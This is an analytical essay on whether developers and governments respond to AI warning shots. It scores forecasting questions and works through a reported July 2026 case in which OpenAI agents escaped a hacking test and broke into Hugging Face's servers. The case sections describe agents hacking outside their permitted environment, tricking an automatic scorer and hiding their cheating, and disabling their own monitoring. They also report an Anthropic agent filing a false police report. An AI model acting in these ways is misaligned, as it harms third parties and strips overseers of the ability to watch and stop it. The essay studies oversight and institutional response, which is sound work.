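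It is easy to verify whether a disaster has recurred, but as with the security robot's collisions, the result can be due to chance. If such disasters happen once every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that five years will pass without another even if nobody responds. If the response halves the rate, there is still a 39% chance of another within five years. The next disaster can also come from a different company, which may never have received the feedback.

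ZD40 instead tests whether harm stays near its peak. It requires accidental damage from AI in 2037–2040 to be within 30% of the damage in the worst three-year period of the decade. This is better than waiting for a single repeat because it uses all the harm in the period, but growing use of AI can hide a successful response.

MD40 describes a good response, so inaction would make it false. It requires an intergovernmental organization that includes the United States and China, promotes standards for AI development, and verifies that members follow them. The organization's budget must be at least $20 million a year, and leaders of AI alignment organizations must agree that the people running it understand existential risk. The budget threshold is low, since the international chemical weapons inspectorate had about $76 million in 2020 and Britain's AI Security Institute spends more than four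 times the threshold.

JL30 examines developers. Its staff wrote two questions from one interview, and the one about ignored concerns has two parts. The largest funders of existential-risk safety work must agree that at least one leading AI project has had little productive communication with safety advocates. In addition, at least one of these must be true by 2030:

- At one of the top three developers, fewer than 5% of research staff work mainly on safety topics relevant to existential risk.
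- One of the top three has published nothing since 2025 that cites the most relevant safety research.
- In a poll of research scientists at top developers, 60% see no value in such research or have no opinion.

The staffing figure is the best of these because changing it costs a company real money. A single citation in a footnote, which costs nothing, would make the second item false. None of the three is tied to a particular warning, so JL30 can measure whether developers neglect safety but not whether they ignored a warning they received.

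### What the final questions left out

Experts mentioned inadequate responses more often than the finished questions do.

| Question | What the expert described | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| CX30 | AI shuts many people out of some part of life, and the response is insufficient | The response disappeared |
| HS30b | AI wrecks social institutions, and people respond inadequately or don't care | The response disappeared |
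| JL50 | Deceptive AI causes costly harm, nobody has good ideas, and politicians show little interest | Only the harm and its recurrence remain |
| MD40 | An AI disaster leads to strong international coordination | The disaster disappeared |
| MQ30 | No progress on public debate or regulation by 2030 | Private investment and a poll replaced regulation |
| CG40 | The world has not adequately stepped up regulation of powerful AI | Nobody completed the question |

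CX30 and CX50 came from the same interview, and the expert asked for both to include an insufficient response. For CX30, the examples of such a response were a "crappy workaround" and "security theater". The final CX30 is true if, for instance, AI systems stop 1% of a country's people from using their money for a year, or stop 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It would still be true if the government then compensated everyone and banned the system responsible.

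JL50 leaves out even more. It requires an AI-caused event by 2040 that kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion in damage, and a second such event at least two years later, by 2050. The two-year gap is sensible because it gives governments time to act before a repeat counts. But an AI-controlled airliner could crash in 2030, killing 200 people, and an unrelated trading system could lose $2 billion in 2049. JL50 would then be true even if governments had passed strict laws after the crash and neither system had deceived anyone.

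The study doesn't explain these cuts, but its method encouraged them. The question writers wanted criteria that people could apply without dispute, and they sometimes removed conditions to make an event more probable, which also made the question easier to forecast. Requiring an inadequate response adds a condition that is hard to judge. CG40 asked about regulation without requiring a disaster, so it would have been the most direct test of whether institutions ignore warnings about AI, but it is the one for which nobody wrote criteria.

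### Whether warning shots raise or lower the risk

On average, the worried experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 17%. If CX30 happened, they would multiply that by 1.9, to about 32%. They would multiply the 17% by 1.4 after ZA50, in which a developer shuts down an expensive AI system that has sought power, and by 1.1 after ZD30, in which an AI system from a leading developer behaves deceptively. If ZA50 did not happen by 2050, their estimate would fall to about 10%.

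A warning shot can raise such estimates, because it is evidence that AI is dangerous, and lower them, because it may prompt people to act. Suppose a forecaster starts at 17%, would go to 30% if a warning shot drew no response, and thinks a strong response would halve that to 15%. If the forecaster thinks a strong response is 50% likely, the warning shot raises the overall estimate to 22.5%. At 90% likely, the estimate falls slightly, to 16.5%. The direction of the change depends partly on how likely the forecaster thinks a strong response is.

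By contrast, the 11 participants in a related study who were worried about AI expected a lower risk of existential catastrophe if there were "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills many people or does great damage. This was mostly because they thought leaders and the public would take the danger more seriously. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also included 11 skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and released it in 2024.

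Many of the same experts took part in both studies, so the kind of warning may explain the difference. Deaths are more likely to provoke a reaction than frozen bank accounts, and a society that had let AI take over its administration might find it hard to reverse course. The difference could also be due to chance, as only five experts rated CX30.

In the 2023 study, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. So at least some worried experts had underestimated how much attention a new model would attract.

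The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey, conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

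Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

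The export controls on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. Under the question's wording, they correctly did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. But they were the most forceful response of the year, and someone who used this question alone to judge whether governments respond to warnings would have missed them.

The institute asked about harmful events and government restrictions separately, so the survey doesn't show whether forecasters expect harmful events to lead to restrictions. Some forecasters wrote that warning events would trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. It would be better to ask forecasters how likely a restriction is in the two years after a harmful event, and how likely it is in two years without a harmful event.

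### Whether ZD30 and ZA50 have already come true

ZD30 has come true, at least by its wording. The easiest of the three ways it can come true is for a top developer to report publicly that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in "deceptive" behavior. OpenAI did this in December 2024, when it wrote in its safety report on o1, then its most capable model, that a monitor had flagged a small fraction of the model's answers as deceptive. In the summer of 2023, superforecasters had given ZD30 a 32% chance by 2030, and experts had given it 66%.

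This differs from the expert's original idea. In the interview note, an AI system does something bad after deployment, and an analysis then finds that it was no mistake. The study's short summary of ZD30 also mentions a costly incident, but the full criteria don't require one if the developer makes the report itself. The July 2026 break-in matches the original idea better. It would satisfy a stricter part of ZD30 if an inquiry by the company or a government found that the agents may have deceived OpenAI.

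ZA50 is harder to call. It requires a developer to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after the system has shown one of several kinds of power-seeking behavior. Autonomous hacking is one of those kinds, so the July 2026 break-in satisfies that part. Whether the rest is satisfied depends on what "disable" means. ZA50 has come true if stopping the running agents is enough, but no public case clearly qualifies if the developer has to take the whole model out of service because of what it did. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models doesn't settle this, because the government acted over a way for users to bypass the safeguards. A strict judge should leave ZA50 open.

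ZA50 has another flaw as a warning sign. It would not come true if a developer saw its model hacking other companies and kept it running, because nobody would have tried to shut the model down. The experts said they would be less worried if ZA50 never happened, but it could also never happen because developers ignored the warning completely.

### Who decides what is enough

People who agree that a response is needed differ widely on what would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept only a halt to frontier development. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. Karnofsky would judge companies partly by whether they keep improving imperfect rules. The legislators who passed SB 53 required little more than disclosure.

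Some of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 17% and would tolerate 1% needs a response that removes 94% of that risk. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study averaged 0.25%, so they would be under that limit without any response. But people with low estimates don't always tolerate more risk. One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study considered even a 1% risk high. Another wanted the same policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

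Supporters of a halt have a good argument against small improvements. If a company halves the number of break-ins by its current models, that may be little evidence that it could control a much more capable one. Supporters of incremental rules can answer that legislators often pass a weak law first and strengthen it later, as Congress did with aviation security. Testers can check whether AI laws also get stronger.

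If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a halt is a reasonable threshold for judging whether humanity is safe. But an institution can respond to warnings with a serious and costly effort that still falls short of a halt, so anyone who wants to know whether officials can be persuaded should look at lower thresholds too.

Letting a panel of experts decide, as CX50 does, mostly shifts the dispute to who should be on the panel. JL30 relies on funders of safety work and MD40 on leaders of alignment organizations, who may well set a higher threshold than other people. In the 2023 study, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, yet the two groups barely converged. One of their main disagreements was how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI, so a panel drawn from either group would probably reproduce that group's view.

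If each side has registered its threshold in advance, in terms that a clerk could check, the panel only has to establish what happened.

### A written test

The warning is an incident in which an AI system made by a frontier developer breaks into another organization's computers without a human having told it to, and the developer, the victim or a government confirms this. The more serious harm it points to is an AI system that its developer can't stop. Day 0 for each addressee is the day they learned of the break-in, or the day of public confirmation if nobody can establish when they learned of it.

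Coders publish a result for each addressee of a warning after 30 days, six months and two years. Each addressee also has a deciding window, based on how fast it can act. Coders list actions taken after that window as "late" and don't change the verdict.

| Addressee | Deciding window | Actions that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the AI system | 30 days | New limits on what its agents can reach, or a halt to the activity that led to the break-in |
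| Each other frontier developer | Six months | The same, or a tighter clause on containment in its safety framework |
| The US executive branch | Six months | A binding order or an enforcement action on the control of AI agents |
| The US Congress | Two years | A law on the same subject, signed by the president |

Statements, hearings and inquiries do not qualify, but coders record them.

Every three months, at least 20 forecasters whose past forecasts have been scored estimate how likely each addressee is to take a qualifying action within its deciding window if no such break-in occurs. The last estimate before Day 0 is the baseline. Coders also save copies of all relevant bills, budgets and published plans from before that day.

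Two years after Day 0, coders check each threshold separately. The break-in rate is the number of break-ins per million hours of agent activity, including attempts that a safeguard stopped.

| Threshold | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The rate of break-ins has fallen by half | Developers have a legal duty to report break-ins |
| Middle | It has fallen by 90%, and outside auditors confirm this | An authority can block a model that fails independent tests |
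| High | The developer has stopped training more capable models | Governments enforce a halt on all frontier developers |

**The verdicts.** Coders give a separate verdict for each addressee and each meaning of "ignored".

| Meaning of "ignored" | Confirmed | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did nothing | The deciding window closes without so much as a statement or an inquiry | It takes a qualifying action in the window | It only makes statements or holds inquiries, or the window is still running |
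| It did only what it would have done anyway | It carries out an earlier plan unchanged, or takes no qualifying action when the baseline was below 10% | It acts when the baseline was below 10%, and dated records connect the action to the warning | Any other result |
| It did not do enough | It misses the named threshold after two years | It meets the named threshold | Two years have not passed, or there are too few break-ins to measure a change |

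Anyone who judges a response "not enough" must say which threshold they are using. For example, if Congress passes a reporting law and nothing else, the claim that warnings are ignored is refuted at the low threshold and confirmed at the other two.

Defenders of the claim nominate two judges, critics nominate two, and those four choose a fifth. No judge may work for an addressee or own a stake in one. The judges decide by majority whether an action took place and whether it fits the table, and they publish any dissent. If a developer refuses to release its rate of break-ins, the judges treat the threshold as missed, so that a company can't avoid an unfavorable verdict by keeping the rate secret.

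**Combining cases.** One warning often leaves the second meaning undecided, so coders also pool results from separate warnings. Suppose there are ten warnings, each with a 20% baseline chance of action, and an addressee who heeds warnings would act 60% of the time. If addressees acted after five or more, the claim that warnings change nothing is refuted, because that many actions would occur only about 3% of the time at the baseline rate. If they acted after two or fewer, the claim is confirmed, because addressees who heeded warnings would act that rarely only about 1% of the time. Three or four actions leave the claim undecided. Several addressees' reactions to the same break-in count as one case, and coders choose in advance which addressee represents it.

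## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test case

The July 2026 break-in is the kind of warning the written test covers, but the test is newer than the incident. Nobody set the time windows or collected baseline forecasts before July, so scoring the case shows how the test works more than it settles the argument.

### What happened

In early July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran them in an environment with no intended route to the internet. Many copies of the models, working as agents, got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

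The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' records. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

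The known harm was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The speed of the attack was more worrying. People familiar with it said the agents did in hours what would have taken a talented human hacker a couple of weeks (Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*).

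| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | OpenAI's agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts to probe the site |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, repair it and restart the tests |
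| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, stops the test, traces the break-in to its own agents and says so publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 20 | Another OpenAI agent escapes during training, according to California |
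| September 28 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents inside the company could disable their own monitoring |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| November 30 | Britain proposes an international agreement on human control of AI |
| December 5 | Latest date for the scores below |

### The warnings before the break-in

Two employees had written to top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times story of September 2026 based on messages they had seen. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no safeguards.

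OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it recognized "a need to move faster" on security, as quoted in DT Next's reprint of the full story, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. In the quoted reply, he neither confirms nor disputes the exchange of emails.

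OpenAI's own report describes three more warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission. The report mentions no action in response. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an internal service had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' access and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. They restarted the hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

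Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. That is accurate for May and June, but in July the company acted and the repair failed. The three readings of "ignored" distinguish these cases.

| Warning to OpenAI | It did nothing | It did only what it would have done anyway | It did not do enough |
|---|---|---|---|
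| Employees' emails | Confirmed, if the employees' account is right | Confirmed, because the release schedule stood | Confirmed |
| Late May sighting | Probably confirmed | Probably confirmed | Confirmed |
| June 27 alert | Open, because staff investigated | Confirmed, because the test went on unchanged | Confirmed |
| July 5 alert | Refuted | Probably refuted | Confirmed |

The last column doesn't need a precise threshold here, because the escapes continued after every warning. But hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it was. The staff on duty saw agents hacking during a hacking test, and had to recognize that the agents had gone outside the exercise. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. To judge the staff fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts that spring turned out to be harmless, and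 the company's report doesn't give that number.

It is unclear who the addressee was in the July 5 case. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp at the time that the agents were communicating with each other, or how much that mattered. Yet one of its teams had seen agents do this in late May. The company therefore had the information, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not. A coder who enters only "OpenAI" as the addressee will miss this distinction, which matters for fixing the problem because better judgment among the leaders would not have helped without better reporting to them.

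OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face on May 13. Months later, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that they had hijacked two accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. There is no evidence that this led to a breach. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing a "clear warning sign". OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described.

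Under the coding rule, the probing was not a warning to OpenAI in May, because the company had apparently not noticed it. This is a weakness in the rule, since a company that monitors its models badly will receive fewer warnings and so have fewer to ignore. In this case the employees' emails make up for the missing warning, because the employees were complaining about poor monitoring. If executives had acted on the emails, somebody at the company might have learned of the May probing.

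Anthropic had also given a public warning to every other frontier developer, including OpenAI. In April it disclosed that a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system, and that the model had escaped and then taken further steps nobody had asked for. This was weaker evidence than the events inside OpenAI, because the researcher had asked for the escape, but it showed that isolation could fail.

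Five people told reporters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Outside researchers also describe poor responses to their reports. When the security company Hacktron reported in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's security chief called its methods "pretty sad", though he later apologized and OpenAI paid $6,500 for the finding. In September, another group's report went unaddressed until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw. OpenAI did respond in both cases, though slowly, and DT Next's text says that the employees' own concerns were brushed aside by the company "or acted on too slowly". Because the reporters started from a disaster, their story would also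 be unlikely to include concerns that executives acted on promptly.

### Whether the break-in was a warning shot

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". It describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

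Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to describing the incident as a loss of control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also impatient with what he calls "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He attributes the break-in to a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. On that view, OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a test environment with known kinds of weakness, and calling the models "rogue" shifts the blame from the company to its software.

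OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards, and the agents were pursuing a goal that the company had given them. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert of July 19. In OpenAI's later experiments, giving the models the instructions that its public products use made them over 100 times less likely to compromise computers during the same test.

However, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked another company. Hundreds of agents joined in without instructions, and some tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. If "control" means knowing what a system is doing and being able to stop it, OpenAI did not meet the first condition for most of July.

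The dispute matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but the coding rule doesn't depend on it. Carelessness at a leading developer and unexpected ability in its models both make it more likely that there will be an AI system its developer can't stop. The event also took place outside the laboratory, so it qualifies as a warning shot whichever description is right.

### A ledger of later actions

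The ledger lists each action separately from the evidence that the incident caused it.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Evidence that the incident caused it | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 19–25 | OpenAI | Stops the test, cuts network access and shuts down the research model | Direct | Some repairs from July 5–6 |
| July 28 | Over 1,100 AI company employees | Open letter to the US government | The text doesn't mention it, but some signers cite recent events | Anthropic made a similar call in June |
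| August 26 | OpenAI | Plan of action | Direct | Many of the training methods |
| Late August | Alabama | Subpoena to OpenAI | Direct | Nothing known |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Discloses pauses in some tests and training | It cites incidents with its own models | Nothing known |
| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley | Inquiry into OpenAI | Direct, along with wider warnings about AI | Nothing known |
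| September | United States and China | Dialogue on AI | Not established | Not established |
| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most advanced models and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Indirect, because newer escapes and researchers' concerns came first | The July review of its models |
| October | Anthropic | Cuts live internet access in internal tests of agents | It cites its own findings | A review that began in July |
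| November 16 | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Direct | A subpoena from October |
| November 30 | United Kingdom | Proposal for an international agreement | Not established | Preparations for its 2027 presidency of the G20 |

The open letter is the easiest entry to misread. Its full text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. News reports connected it to OpenAI's disclosure because it appeared one week later. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) stresses that the signers wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause now.

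The idea of a slowdown also predated the incident. In June Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to be able to "slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The incident may well have led some people to sign. One signer from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more work than people had thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign, but he said the same day that the break-in was fueling "long term questions" and that the industry might have to slow down (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

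The letter is better coded as a new warning, addressed to the US government and dated July 28, than as an addressee's response to an earlier one. Employees can't bind their employers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements count as symbolic because they changed no practice. Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that it played down the chance that AI destroys civilization. A letter of September 4, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, should also be coded as a new warning. In it, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked developers to agree among themselves on how to pace their work.

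Anthropic's pause is harder to code. According to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), the company stopped external hacking tests after incidents in July, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended high-risk training environments for several weeks. It also introduced a system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, though some of the riskiest environments were still waiting for review.

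Anthropic said it paused because of its own models' behavior, which would explain the pause even without the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for such behavior. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that, in a review that began in July, the company found a later set of problems, including a false murder report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. If Anthropic ordered that review after July 21, the Hugging Face incident was probably part of the cause. A dated internal message would settle the question.

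There is better evidence that Anthropic had not planned to pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. The company's delay to its next model in November belongs in a different entry, because its October filing linked the delay to protecting models from theft (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*).

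There is little record of action in Congress. The French site Gameblog's *Intelligence artificielle : 1 319 employés d'OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta et Google DeepMind* reports that Altman met Senators Mark Warner and Raphael Warnock on July 29 and told reporters he had discussed the "need to slow down" with the White House. Hawley's inquiry followed in September, but neither the talks with senators nor the inquiry has led to a law.

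California went furthest of the governments by suing OpenAI, though no court has ruled yet. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about the safety of its work. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and listed what it had done since July.

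According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Most of the 80 were probably minor, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The penalties may also be small. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, so a court order would matter far more to OpenAI than the fine.

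The two international entries have the weakest link to the incident. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the dialogue would come with a channel for AI incidents. The timing and subject fit, but they don't show why the two governments acted. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover disclosure of incidents and independent checks, but it binds nobody so far.

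### What became of OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's first promises, on July 21, were modest. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that they included strict controls on testing while the company repaired the flaws. OpenAI then went well beyond them. By July 23 it had reported shutting down every task that used the research model's family and had locked away the models, although it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it.

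The August plan mixes finished work with intentions, sometimes under the same heading of "changes made". A coder has to separate them.

| Part of the plan | In place by August 26 | Still under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A requirement to run high-risk model code in isolated virtual machines | Tighter network limits on all research computers |
| Monitoring | Automated review of frontier models' reasoning and actions in training and tests | Coverage of every model that can use tools |
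| Stopping a run | Staff on call at all hours, who should pause a run if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Automatic shutdown when staff do not answer |
| Escalation | An existing safety incident plan | Severity levels, and rules on who can stop what |

OpenAI calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was assessing its own work and already knew what the agents had done. The monitoring faced a harder test in September. California alleges that on September 20 an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring caught it within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

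If the allegation is right, detection had improved from a week to minutes, but the ability to stop a run had not kept up. OpenAI had listed the automatic shutdown among the unfinished pieces in August. Two hours is four times the 30 minutes the plan gives staff to dismiss a severe alert, although the complaint's account doesn't include how severe this alert was.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that one of its latest models had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review of older records had found other cases that had gone unnoticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. These disclosures are evidence against the plan's success but also evidence of the company's candor. A tester should interpret them carefully,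 because a company that looks harder will find more incidents, and the number it reports can rise while the true number falls.

### Scores

OpenAI's Day 0 is July 20, when it found evidence that its own agents were involved, and its deciding window closed on August 19. For the others, Day 0 is July 21, the date of the public confirmation. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had contacted the US government earlier but gave no date. The deciding windows run until January 21, 2027 for other developers and the US executive branch, and until July 2028 for Congress. The written test has no rows for California or Britain, so the table applies the US executive branch's six-month rule to both.

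Strictly speaking, the readings in the last two columns of the table are open for everyone on both dates, because there are no baseline forecasts and two years have not passed, so those columns show only which way the evidence leans.

| Addressee | "It did nothing", day 30 | "It did nothing", December 5 | "It would have done the same anyway" | "It did not do enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refuted | Refuted | Probably false | Unclear without a rate of break-ins |
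| Anthropic | Open | Refuted | Unclear, because it had incidents of its own | Unclear without a rate of break-ins |
| Google and Meta | Open | Open | No qualifying action known | Unclear without a rate of break-ins |
| US executive branch | Open | Open | No qualifying action known | Below the low threshold so far |
| US Congress | Open | Open | No qualifying action known | Below the low threshold so far |
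| California | Open | Refuted | Probably false | Below the low threshold, but it has a partial reporting law |
| United Kingdom | Open | Open | No qualifying action known | Below the low threshold so far |

Anthropic had probably begun its pause by August 20, but outsiders learned of it only on August 31. On day 30, a coder could have recorded only Anthropic's support for the open letter. OpenAI's halt was easier to see because Altman had said in July that the company had stopped training some models. The dates of that halt, however, came out a week after OpenAI's window closed.

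Judges could disagree about whether California meets the written test, which accepts "an enforcement action on the control of AI agents". A suit by an attorney general is an enforcement action in the ordinary sense, but it does not reach the top of the ladder of responses until a court stops or punishes somebody. The state's existing law, SB 53, requires developers to report only some break-ins. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 private ones suggests how many can remain unknown to the public.

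Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wrote on September 29 that "government does nothing to stop them". He was right about binding action, because although Alabama had sent a subpoena and a senator had opened an inquiry, no government had stopped anything by then. California sued seven weeks later. On September 29 it was still too early to judge any government, because none of the windows had closed.

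### What one case can establish

Some of OpenAI's response, such as shutting the software down, is only weak evidence that it heeds warnings. A company that discovers its software attacking a third party will nearly always shut it down, if only for legal reasons. Suppose a company that heeds warnings would shut it down 95% of the time and one that ignores them would do so 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the shutdown raises the probability that the company heeds warnings to only 54%.

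The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because it was expensive. If a company that heeds warnings would take such a step 40% of the time and one that ignores them 10% of the time, the same calculation gives an 80% probability that the company heeds warnings. These percentages are invented, but a company that heeds warnings is surely more likely to take such a step than one that ignores them.

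That decision also allows a comparison of two warnings within one company. Months before July, employees raised concerns about safety in testing, but the company kept to its release schedule. In September, it held back a release because researchers raised security concerns. The two warnings were not identical, and one pair proves little, but a company that simply ignored warnings would have treated them alike.

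A series of warnings to one recipient would be the most useful evidence for forecasting, and OpenAI's record comes close to that. OpenAI apparently did nothing in May, investigated in June, made repairs in early July and shut down a model family later that month. Its September response cost it the most, though the escape that California describes did much less damage than the July break-in. If people grow used to such events, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, OpenAI's responses should have become weaker over time.

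However, publicity and legal danger grew over the same months. By September several attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve documents or sent it questions, and the whole industry was watching. The series therefore can't show whether the company learned from its accidents or feared being sued. This matters for AI accidents that stay secret, because only a company that learns from its accidents would respond to those.

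The incident also can't show how governments would react to mass deaths. It killed nobody, and its victim was a technology company that most voters had never heard of. The governments' slow start is consistent with both indifference and a sensible view that a break-in at one company didn't call for emergency laws.

In a pooled test, the result would depend on which addressee represents the case. If it is OpenAI, the case counts as a warning that was acted on, and if it is Congress, the case stays open until 2028. Someone choosing now could therefore select the addressee that gives the result they want.

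The Hugging Face incident is also the most famous of more than 80 at OpenAI, and its fame probably increased the response. Others involved the Wikimedia Foundation, a widely used library of software packages and Australian government websites. A random sample of all the incidents, with the date OpenAI learned of each and what it changed afterwards, would be better evidence of how the company treats warnings than any further study of this one. California's lawyers may be able to obtain those records, and a trial could make some of them public.
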